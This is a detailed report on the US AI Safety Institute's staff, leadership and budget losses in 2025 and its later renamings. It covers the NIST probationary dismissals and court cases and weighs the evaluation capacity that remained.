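# Staff, leadership and budget losses at the US government's AI evaluation institute in 2025, and the capacity that remained

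## What was the US AI Safety Institute when 2025 began?

The US AI Safety Institute was a small office of the US Commerce Department that tested advanced AI models for the government and wrote voluntary guidance for the companies that build them. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement science and technical standards. In January 2025 the institute was about fourteen months old. Within the year its founding director left, its staff faced the threat of mass dismissal, NIST shrank, and the department renamed the institute. In late 2026 it still exists, under a third name. How much the losses of 2025 mattered depends on the institute's evaluation capacity beforehand, meaning how much testing it could do in a given time and how difficult that testing could be.

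### A testing office with no power to compel

NIST, founded in 1901, develops reliable ways to measure things and publishes standards that companies mostly adopt because they find them useful. It had worked on AI for years before the institute existed. Elham Tabassi, a senior NIST scientist, had led the writing of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling the harms AI can cause.

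President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The US AI Safety Institute was launched the following month as part of NIST's response to the order, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo then chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped shape the order, as director and Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

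An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The institute remained open because the Commerce Department had set it up as an office of NIST. But Congress had never written the institute into law, so a commerce secretary could change its name and mission by announcement.

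Kelly described the institute's work in a July 2024 interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). The institute would test new models before release, publish guidance, and do research to improve both. It was not a regulator, and companies did not have to follow its draft guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models, which came out that month with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. Gregory Allen, the interviewer, suggested that customers could still apply pressure. He said a bank's technology chief, for example, could read the document and ask Google or Microsoft whether they followed its recommendations.

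Biden's order did make one demand of industry, which was that companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times the scale of most models then on the market, would have to tell the government about those models and any attempts the companies had made to get them to misbehave. A different Commerce office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, held the power to require these reports and had not finished the rules when Kelly spoke.

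The institute therefore got access to unreleased models only if their makers agreed. Kelly thought they would, since a serious accident could set the whole industry back and the government had knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that companies lacked. That argument is reasonable, but it makes access depend on the institute having something to offer. If it lost its best people, it would have less to bargain with, whereas a regulator could still demand documents.

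### What an evaluation takes

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold up. Evaluating an unreleased model first requires access to it. Until the summer of 2024, the institute had only general promises that leading companies had made to the White House and to the G7 group of rich democracies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. According to ANSI, these agreements set up access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported that the institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

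Then somebody has to choose or build the test. The easiest option is a public benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes practised joint testing by running three of these on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. The benchmarks covered school mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in fourteen languages. NIST acknowledged that the first two were probably saturated, meaning that good models already scored near the top and the results no longer showed which was better. Even with a freely available model and known answers, the institutes' technical experts met every week for the exercise.

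Tests for dangerous abilities rarely come with a list of correct answers, so testers need to know the subject. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a tester must know which steps are hard for a novice, what a useful answer would look like, and which details are too sensitive to publish. A hacking test needs someone who can build a realistic target and recognise a partial break-in. The two tests need different specialists, and a strong security researcher cannot simply replace a missing biologist.

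In many of the harder evaluations, called "agent-based", testers connect the model to tools, such as a command line, and leave it to work through a task of many steps. The technical report on OpenAI's o1 model by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) includes tests of this kind for software and AI development, with results for each task. If the software connecting the model to its tools is poorly built, the model will look weaker than it is, and the tester may not notice.

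The results also need interpreting. A low score could mean that the model lacks the skill, that it refused, or that the test setup interfered. Tests of safeguards may produce far too many answers for staff to read, so testers have a second language model grade them. An appendix to the report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes how the American team developed and instructed its automated grader. A bad grader can spoil a whole evaluation without producing any obvious error, and catching that takes someone who knows both the subject and the models.

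This is why a few specialists mattered so much. In the interview, Allen recalled wondering who in the government was qualified to test companies' models when the companies first promised to allow it. Kelly's answer began with Paul Christiano, who had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its later behaviour. According to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, his job was to design and conduct the tests himself, with a focus on abilities that bear on national security. When a team relies on so few specialists, one resignation can end a whole line of testing while barely changing the headcount.

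Some of the expertise was elsewhere in government. Kelly described drawing on the defence and intelligence agencies for cyber questions, and on the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Health for biological ones. Those agencies' experts would remain if the institute's own staff left, but someone at the institute would still have to turn their knowledge into a working test.

### The position in January 2025

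Apart from the practice run on Llama, the institute's public testing record at the start of 2025 consisted of only two pre-release model evaluations, both done with the UK AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, in February 2025).

The US institute worked quickly for an office whose director had been in post only since February. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the two institutes published their test results on 19 November, less than three months after the company agreements. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes' report on it came out the same month. OpenAI's safety documentation for o1 confirmed that both governments had tested a version of the model before launch.

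The British institute did part of this work. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) quoted its description of the Sonnet evaluation as "separate but complementary tests", covering biology, cyberattacks, software and safeguards. The British institute was also much larger. In July 2024 Allen put its budget at £50 million a year, about $65 million, with dozens of technical staff already hired, and Kelly said that her team had used evaluations the British had built. The two reports therefore overstate what the American staff could have done alone.

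The size of the US institute's staff is harder to establish. Kelly gave no headcount in the interview, and neither did the two Commerce announcements of her leadership team, which name seven people in all. One of the seven, the political scientist Rob Reich, was on leave from Stanford University, and staff counts may differ on whether to include someone in his position.

Agencies partly avoid this problem by counting staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two half-time employees make one FTE. The unit works better for budgeting than for tracking departures. The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so an employee who quits at the end of March still adds half an FTE to that year's total. An office that loses much of its staff in spring can therefore report a much smaller drop for the year.

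The same documents do not give the number of staff on probation, but the institute's short history suggests that many were. Federal workers are on probation for the first year or two of a post, when the government can dismiss them more easily. The institute launched in November 2023 and got its director in February 2024, so when 2025 began nobody had held a job there for more than fourteen months, and most people had probably held one for less than a year. Long-serving NIST employees such as Tabassi would have been safer. The recruits from universities and AI companies, whom the institute had hired for their technical skill, were the most exposed.

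The institute's budget is usually given as about $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026, reports that figure as the annual allocation, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. It is an approximation for January 2025.

Reports about federal money often confuse the budget request with the enacted budget. The request is the president's yearly spending proposal to Congress, and it has no force until Congress acts. The enacted budget is what Congress has passed into law for a fiscal year. When a headline reports a cut in the request, Congress may still ignore the proposal or even vote for an increase.

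### Three names

The institute was first renamed in June 2025. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a plan to keep "safety" in the name and a draft press release that left the institute with largely the same responsibilities. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025), slides that NIST's acting director showed to an advisory committee the following week, confirmed that the institute would remain inside NIST and work with the AI programmes of the agency's Information Technology Laboratory.

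The institute's mission changed less than the government's tone. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the secretary complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, but his list of tasks kept voluntary agreements with developers and tests for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Kelly had described the mission as advancing the science of AI safety, including open-ended research into how models work and guidance on AI-generated images and video. The 2025 list dropped that research and guidance. It added assessments of foreign AI systems, including a search for hidden backdoors, reports on how the United States compared with its competitors, and an instruction to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety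 Institute* (2025) described the change as a shift towards the commercial potential of AI, with safety testing continuing. Staff kept the most demanding part of their old job and took on new subjects.

The second renaming followed a change in the government's vocabulary and had little to do with the institute itself. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the new term has the same legal definition as the old one. By 12 October, Reuters was calling the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

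The wording of its mission has barely changed. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is the one from June 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI", except that the 2025 list included working with the Information Technology Laboratory and the current one refers only to "NIST staff".

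## Who left the institute's leadership, and who replaced them?

In 2024, the Commerce Department named seven people to lead the institute. Within three weeks of Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, one of them had left and another had a job lined up outside government. The person in charge of testing stayed much longer. The institute seems to have had a permanent director for only about three of the 21 months from February 2025 to November 2026.

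### The founding director

Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the institute for a year, left on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after the inauguration. She announced her departure on LinkedIn, writing that she was "confident that AISI's future is bright", Insurance Journal reported. According to Reuters, she had overseen the institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and its work with similar bodies abroad.

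Kelly's exit looks like ordinary turnover at a change of administration. Whitford (2025), in *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*, pointed to her strong ties to the Biden administration, and officials that close to one president rarely stay on under the next. Kelly later joined Anthropic, where she is Head of Beneficial Deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Anthropic was one of the two companies whose models she had arranged to test.

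The long vacancy that followed was less ordinary. NIST, the institute's parent agency, had no permanent head either. Axios (2025) reported on 10 February that Craig Burkhardt was acting director, that he could serve until roughly August, and that Trump had nominated nobody. Burkhardt was still acting director in June, when his slide of leadership changes listed seven other officials, six of them in acting posts, including the chief financial officer and the chief counsel. The Senate confirmed Arvind Raman as NIST director on 18 May 2026, and he took office on 30 June, according to ANSI (2026). So for well over a year, NIST had no confirmed director to argue for the institute with the commerce secretary.

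Within days of Kelly's departure, governments met in Paris for an AI summit on 10 and 11 February. The institute did not take part, as Axios later noted, which was an early sign of its weaker standing. Three months earlier, it had been running joint tests with its British and Singaporean counterparts. Kelly's exit probably did not cause the absence, since the White House decides who represents the country at such meetings, but it left the institute without a director to ask for a seat.

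### The other six

Elham Tabassi, the original chief technology officer, had arranged to leave before Kelly did. On 30 January 2025 Brookings (2025), a Washington think tank, announced that she would direct its work on AI and emerging technology. Tabassi was a career civil servant who had served under presidents of both parties for more than 25 years, so the change of administration was not in itself a reason for her to leave. She had probably started planning the move under Biden, because the announcement came ten days after the inauguration and think tanks usually take longer than that to fill a senior post.

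NIST lost its most experienced AI official when she left, but it is unclear how much the institute itself lost. Brookings' *Elham Tabassi* gives her last job at NIST as chief AI adviser to the whole agency, which suggests that she had already handed over her technical post at the institute.

Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who ran the institute's tests, was still there after it changed its name in June 2025. This is the strongest evidence against a general exodus, because he could easily have left. He had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests, and had led a research team at OpenAI. On his personal website, he describes himself as the former technical lead of both the US AI Safety Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the institute was renamed.

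He gave up that role sometime in the following fourteen months. In August 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director but stayed at the institute as a technical adviser. On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that he was joining its board. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Accounts differ on whether he was still in government at that point. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he "served" as an adviser to the institute, but the Foundation used the present tense and said he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations because of his advisory role. He would not have needed to promise this if he had already resigned, so he had not left government by September 2026, nineteen months after Kelly left.

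But the recusal meant he could no longer do the work the institute had hired him to do. The institute had lost its best-known tester, even though a list of its staff and advisers would still have included his name. That loss came after the upheaval of early 2025, and he left the technical lead's job to run a research organisation he had founded. Nothing in his account or the Foundation's suggests that anyone forced him to leave.

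It is unclear when each of the other four left, but some had joined on terms that make a departure unsurprising. Rob Reich, the senior adviser who dealt with civil society groups, was only on leave from Stanford, and such leave ends regardless of who is president. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, ran the AI division of a research institute at the University of Southern California. He may never have given up that job, since the Department of Commerce described it in the present tense when it announced his appointment in April 2024.

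Before joining the institute, Mara Quintero Campbell had helped manage 300 staff at the department's Economic Development Administration. At the institute she was both chief of staff and acting chief operating officer. By March 2026 Andrew Kane was chief of staff, so Campbell had left at least that post, though she may have moved elsewhere in government. Mark Latonero, head of international engagement, had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House and before that at NIST. The institute's first setback, in Paris, was in international engagement.

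None of these four ran tests. Losing Campbell could slow the hiring of testers, and losing Latonero could weaken cooperation with foreign institutes, but neither loss would stop an evaluation already under way. Of the seven leaders, Christiano mattered most to evaluation capacity, and he stayed while NIST's probationary employees faced dismissal in early 2025.

### Fourteen months without a clear head

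Who ran the institute between Kelly's departure and April 2026 is unclear. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Burkhardt spoke for it when its name changed in June 2025, but probably neither was choosing which models to test.

The best clue to the institute's leadership is a set of slides from 27 March 2026, when NIST updated its outside advisory committee on its AI work (NIST, 2026). The slides introduce the institute through Kane, its chief of staff, and name no director, which suggests that the post was either empty or filled temporarily. A chief of staff can keep an office running but usually lacks the rank to settle a dispute with another agency or negotiate with the head of an AI company.

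The government was giving the institute more work at the time. The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, made over 90 recommendations, more than 25 of which named NIST. Several fell to the institute, including national security evaluations and studies of Chinese models. The administration then left the directorship open for another nine months, which suggests neglect, or disagreement over who should have the job, more than a plan to let the institute decline.

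### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the institute. He left the post after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported the department's account that Burns was still completing his hiring paperwork when it picked someone else. An official thanked him and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. The accounts mostly agree on the events, since someone four days into a federal job would still be doing paperwork, but the department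 did not give a reason for its decision.

The Anthropic explanation is plausible, because the company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. The government's treatment of the company was inconsistent, however. Mitchell noted that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model, Mythos Preview, at the same time.

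Burns's removal matters for recruitment as well as for the directorship. Many people who know how to test the most advanced models learned to do it at the companies that build them, as Christiano did at OpenAI. If past work for Anthropic rules out a candidate, the institute has fewer qualified people to choose from, and researchers considering a move from a company to government have reason to worry that their own employer could fall out of favour too.

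Chris Fall, a science administrator, got the job instead. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a research nonprofit, according to MeriTalk. He had been in the job for three months when the Commerce Department confirmed, on 20 July 2026, that he was resigning. The department did not say why, but a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*).

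That claim has some support, because the same official said that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates to succeed Fall. But the department did not describe the job as temporary until Fall was leaving. In April, its spokesman gave no hint of a short stay, calling Fall the "next Director" and praising the scientific leadership he would bring.

Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director of the institute three weeks after taking over NIST, and ran both. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. On 8 November, almost four months later, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that Raman was still acting director.

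The Trump administration had appointed both Burns and Fall, so their departures were not ordinary turnover between administrations. By the time they left, a year after the losses of early 2025, the administration had also renamed the institute and rewritten its mission to suit its own priorities.

### What a director does for a testing body

NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* page lists the director's duties as leading and managing the institute and coordinating its work with AI projects across the government. Much of this work is persuasion, because the institute cannot compel anyone to cooperate.

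The March 2026 slides outline the delicate terms on which companies hand over unreleased models. The institute shares its results with the company in confidence, and the company waives its terms of service, which would otherwise forbid testers from trying to break the model's safeguards. A company's lawyers will want a senior government official to back such an arrangement.

The institute's work with outside organizations held up surprisingly well without a permanent director. It had agreements with two AI companies in August 2024 and apparently with three by March 2026. It also had arrangements with groups such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Some of these arrangements gave it private benchmarks that models are unlikely to have seen in training. Quartz (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had also committed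 to submit new models for testing.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and never explained why, according to The Next Web. The following month the president asked companies, in an executive order, to submit new models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Access to models therefore seems to have widened while the directorship was empty or changing hands. The technical staff may have kept the companies' trust, or the companies may have wanted good relations with the White House and cared little who ran the institute.

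Hiring is harder to judge. After the AI Action Plan came out, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited outside experts to work with the institute as employees or guest researchers. In March 2026 NIST asked its advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster, which it would have had little reason to do if hiring had been easy. The lack of a director could well have put candidates off, since they could not know whom they would be working for or whether the institute's priorities would last. But government recruiters face other disadvantages in this field, and those would have remained under any director.

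The institute kept its standing among the government's technical agencies. It chairs a taskforce (TRAINS) on testing AI for national security risks. In March 2026, the other members included the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The taskforce continued to expand after the institute was renamed, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

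The institute's position was weaker among political appointees, where its lack of a director showed most clearly. By autumn 2026, officials outside NIST were taking over management of the institute.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026 Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, at about the time Burns arrived and left, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made.

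The Associated Press reported in November that, according to two former government officials, the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both stories rely on unnamed sources. They differ on whether anyone was changing jobs, but both describe authority over the institute shifting from the Commerce Department to the White House.

Critics told the AP that politics could start to shape decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do such work.

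The institute was never legally independent, because its director always answered, through NIST, to a commerce secretary whom the president had chosen. Lutnick had also told it to resist foreign regulation of American technology, so its testers already worked for people whose job was to help the industry. But NIST has a long reputation for careful measurement, and its career scientists stood between a test result and the politicians who might dislike it. An informal reporting line bypasses those scientists and makes it harder for Congress to find out who decided what.

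In July 2025, Kratsios said that NIST should develop the standards for evaluating AI, after which companies could "do all the evals that they ever imagined", FedScoop reported. That would leave much of the testing to the companies whose models need it, and a manager with this view might see little reason to expand the institute's own testing team. But the White House's Action Plan, published a day earlier, called for the government to build and maintain its own national security evaluations, so his remark cannot have described the whole policy.

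Others told the AP that closeness to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. It could also make the institute's work more useful. A finding that a model can help with cyberattacks is of little use unless someone with authority acts on it, and Cairncross is responsible for national cybersecurity policy. The institute also has a part in the administration's framework for testing models before release, and direct access to the White House could reduce the time companies wait for an answer.

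By November, seven months after Lutnick's invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross, the extra money had not arrived, and the AP still put the institute's allocation at $10 million a year. The critics cited by the AP had not pointed to a specific finding that anyone had changed. The institute had stopped publishing its research by then, which makes such changes harder to detect, but the AP did not report that the White House had ordered the halt.

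The planned transfer of three senior people could also directly reduce the institute's capacity, because the office is so small. Little would change if they kept directing tests from a different building, but the institute would in effect lose them, even without resignations, if White House policy work took up their time. The Information did not publish their names, so it is not known whether any of them were testers.

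## Did the early 2025 layoffs of probationary staff reach the institute?

The layoffs probably did not include the institute's testers. Two weeks after Kelly left, NIST seemed about to dismiss nearly 500 people, with especially heavy losses at the institute. But on 3 March 2025 the Commerce Department dismissed 73 people from NIST, and according to Axios none of them was technical staff. Much of the commentary on the cuts was written in the twelve days before that, when only the larger number was available.

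### From 497 to 73

Axios' *Scoop*, published on 19 February 2025, gave the larger number. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, it reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that all its probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. The 497 included 74 postdoctoral researchers, 57% of the staff who worked on incentives for chip makers, and 67% of those who worked on chip research and development. Both chip teams belonged to CHIPS for America, which NIST ran under a 2022 law that subsidises US semiconductor manufacturing. Axios gave no figure for the institute but described it as "gutted", although the dismissals had not begun.

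Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, was more cautious. Its sources put the total at "as many as roughly 500", and some said officials had not made a final decision on the scope. NIST had already told some employees they would lose their jobs, and Bloomberg wrote that the institute's staff "could also face cuts". The figure of 497 was therefore closer to an upper limit than a confirmed count.

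The institute looked vulnerable because it was new, and Axios reported in a follow-up story that most of its staff were still on probation. It was unclear whether the administration objected to the institute's work or was targeting the employees who were easiest to fire. The first explanation was plausible because Vice President JD Vance had just told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. But the second is enough to explain the institute's vulnerability, since firing probationary staff would hit a fifteen-month-old office especially hard whatever it worked on.

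The dismissals affected 73 people, about 15% of the forecast 497 and about 2% of NIST's workforce. Meyer (2025) put that workforce at roughly 3,400 in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. Axios reported that 42 of the 73 had worked in the CHIPS offices and that the cuts included no technical staff.

The figure of 73 also came from unnamed sources, but court filings support it. On 25 March the Commerce Department told a federal court in Maryland that it had dismissed 762 probationary employees across all its agencies, according to the Commerce Probationary Employees Class' *Appellants' Supplemental Brief in Support of Proposed Post-Probationary Subclass* (2026). A senator's spokesman quoted in FedScoop's *Agencies that fired 25,000 federal workers comply with court-ordered reinstatements* said roughly 650 of them had worked at the National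 Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). If that is right, about 110 came from the rest of the department, which is enough to include NIST's 73 but far too few for 497.

Subtracting the 42 CHIPS employees leaves 31 people who worked elsewhere at NIST. None of the reports on the dismissals places any of them at the institute, and Axios, which had been following the threat to the institute closely, would have had good reason to mention such a loss. If Axios was right about technical staff, the institute lost no testers that day. It could still have lost an administrator or a policy adviser, because the reports do not break the 31 down by office.

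An employee affected by the firings gave GovExec a much larger estimate of the CHIPS losses, saying that two-thirds of the CHIPS for America staff had gone that Monday. Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* includes both that claim and the figure of 42. If both were right, the programme would have had only 63 employees before the firings to handle the $50 billion that Bloomberg described, which seems very few. The employee may have been repeating the planned cuts of 57% and 67%, or describing one office. The two counts may also cover different people, since the employee said the losses were "mostly all probationary", while the 73 were reportedly all on probation. The figure of 42 is safer because it is part of a total that fits the department's own count.

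### Why technical staff kept their jobs

None of the outlets covering the dismissals explained why the technical staff were spared. Axios gave a reason only for some CHIPS employees, who it said kept their jobs because the government was still paying out money to companies.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes how the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, ran the firings of probationary staff. On 20 January, OPM told agencies to list everyone on probation. In February, it told them to dismiss all but the highest performers in "mission critical" roles, and eventually set a deadline of 17 February. NIST had therefore already missed the deadline when Axios published its forecast.

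Agencies could ask OPM for exemptions. The National Transportation Safety Board had to ask twice before it could keep its 20 probationary employees, even though 19 of them were working on two recent air crashes and a bridge collapse. The Justice Department kept its probationary lawyers. A similar exemption for scientists and engineers would have produced the pattern Axios reported at NIST, where technical staff across the agency kept their jobs and the institute got no special treatment.

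OPM's position had also weakened by 3 March, because a judge had ruled on 27 February that it had no authority to order other agencies to make layoffs, according to AIP's *The Week of March 3, 2025* (2025). Zhang's *Judges Order Immediate Re-hiring of Fired Probationary Employees* (2025) reported that the National Science Foundation responded by rehiring 84 of the 86 probationary employees it had dismissed. Commerce went ahead with its dismissals four days after the ruling. It had some legal protection, because it was not among the agencies that Nextgov/FCW's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) listed as subject to the ruling. But the department no longer had much reason to cut as deeply as OPM wanted.

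Howard Lutnick may also have influenced the outcome. The Senate confirmed him as commerce secretary in the week of the forecast, and at his hearing he had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI. Three Democratic members of Congress wrote to him on 25 February objecting to the planned firings. Technology trade groups also wrote, but Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) dates their letters to 6 and 10 March, too late to have affected who kept their jobs on 3 March.

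An exemption for technical roles is the most likely explanation because it accounts for both how many people stayed and which ones. The evidence for it is indirect, though, and a new secretary who valued the scientists could have produced the same result by shortening the layoff list himself.

### The courts, and the one employee who came back

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued Commerce and other defendants on 6 March 2025 over the mass firing of probationary employees. The plaintiffs argued that agencies had skipped the government's formal layoff procedures, known as a reduction in force, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Maryland v. United States Department of Agriculture*. Those procedures include warning states before mass layoffs. On 13 March Judge James Bredar ordered 18 agencies to temporarily reinstate the employees. The order covered NIST because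 it is part of Commerce.

Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025) reported that Commerce put its former employees back on the payroll four days later, but on administrative leave. If the dismissals had included members of the testing team, the judge's order would not have restored any testing.

The reprieve lasted less than a month. On 9 April an appeals court suspended Bredar's order because it thought the government would probably show that the lower court lacked jurisdiction. The Supreme Court had lifted a similar order in a California case the day before. Michigan Public's *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers* (2025) reported that the Supreme Court held that the nonprofits behind that case lacked standing, the legal right to sue, and did not decide whether the firings were lawful. Commerce reimposed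 its dismissals on 10 April and backdated them to the original date. Bloomberg Government's *States Lose Bid to Stop Trump Firing Probationary Workers* (2025) reported that the appeals court found in September that the states also lacked standing.

Judge William Alsup, who was hearing the California case, ruled on 12 September that OPM's directive was unlawful. He also found that OPM had told agencies to fire people under a false pretence. Its template letter gave each employee's performance as the reason, but OPM's internal messages show that the choice of whom to fire depended on how critical the job was.

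Alsup also required Commerce to change the effective date of its dismissals to 9 April or later. This mattered because some employees had reached the end of their probation between late February and 9 April, which gave them much stronger protection against dismissal. Commerce identified 47 such people, according to its *Agency's Opposition to Appellant's Amended Motion for Class Certification* (2026).

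Three of them had worked at NIST. In a sworn declaration attached to that filing, Amy Eckstine, a NIST personnel supervisor, said that in early December 2025 the agency had offered them their jobs back. Two declined and negotiated resignation dates. The third returned to duty on 29 December, nearly ten months after the dismissals. Eckstine did not say which offices they had worked in.

The workers' lawyers said in January 2026 that Commerce had offered nothing to the other 716 people it had dismissed, so it seems only one of NIST's 73 had gone back to work by then. On 15 April 2026 a judge at the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, certified a class covering the whole department, according to Federal Worker Rights' *Department of Commerce probationary employee class action*. This allows the dismissals to be challenged as a group but does not settle whether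 they were lawful. If none of the 73 was technical, as Axios reported, even a victory would do little for AI testing.

### The reactions of February 2025

The institute survived, although Meyer had written on 20 February that it seemed "effectively done for" and that the cuts "may prove fatal" to it. Paul Christiano was still there after the June renaming, and the administration gave the institute new work in July.

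Many of the advocates Meyer quoted were more careful. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group, said the cuts would severely damage the government's work on AI risks "if confirmed". He argued in the center's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) that a cut aimed at newcomers would fall on most of NIST's experts on catastrophic risks, who had only recently left the private sector because the government had only recently started serious work on AI safety. He asked for exceptions, and in the end the cuts did not reach the technical staff.

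Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios that losing so many talented technical employees would gravely undermine American leadership in AI. If Axios's later report is right, the dismissals of 3 March did not cause such a loss. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, argued against eliminating the institute, and the administration did not eliminate it.

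Jim Secreto, deputy chief of staff to the previous commerce secretary, told Axios that even if Trump and Lutnick wanted a different policy, they would do best to keep the technical staff and add to them. Lutnick roughly followed the first part of that advice. The testers stayed through the March dismissals, and three months later he renamed the institute and revised its tasks.

Warnings about the chip programme proved more accurate. Representative Haley Stevens, who had helped write the CHIPS law, objected on 19 February to the gutting of the programme. Its offices lost 42 people to dismissals, fewer than planned.

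Some writers almost immediately treated the forecast as if it had already happened. In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, Frazier (2025) wrote on 21 February that President Trump had "announced plans" to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, although the number came from Axios's unnamed sources. Frazier called the cuts "planned" in several places, but also wrote that Trump was sending a signal to state legislators by "firing hundreds of AI experts", and near the end changed the 497 employees to "500 AI experts". The first job losses in NIST's March round came ten days after the article.

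The description was wrong as well as the timing. The 497 included postdocs from an agency whose work ranges from atomic clocks to bomb detection, and more than half the staff of two chip offices. According to Frazier's own article, the White House had reported hiring 250 AI practitioners for the whole government as of October 2024, which makes a figure of 500 AI experts unlikely.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports* repeated the forecast in its headline and wrongly described the institute as a regulator. On 10 March, Broadband Breakfast correctly distinguished the 70-odd dismissals from the predicted 500, but still wrote that Commerce had "threatened" to fire the larger number. Neither NIST nor the department had publicly confirmed such a plan when the first stories appeared. A reader who finds only the February articles could easily conclude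 that NIST dismissed 500 people and that the institute was eliminated.

### Damage from a threat

The February warnings could still have been partly right, because an office can lose the staff it most needs even if no one is dismissed. People who expect to lose their jobs look for new ones, and the best AI specialists find them fastest.

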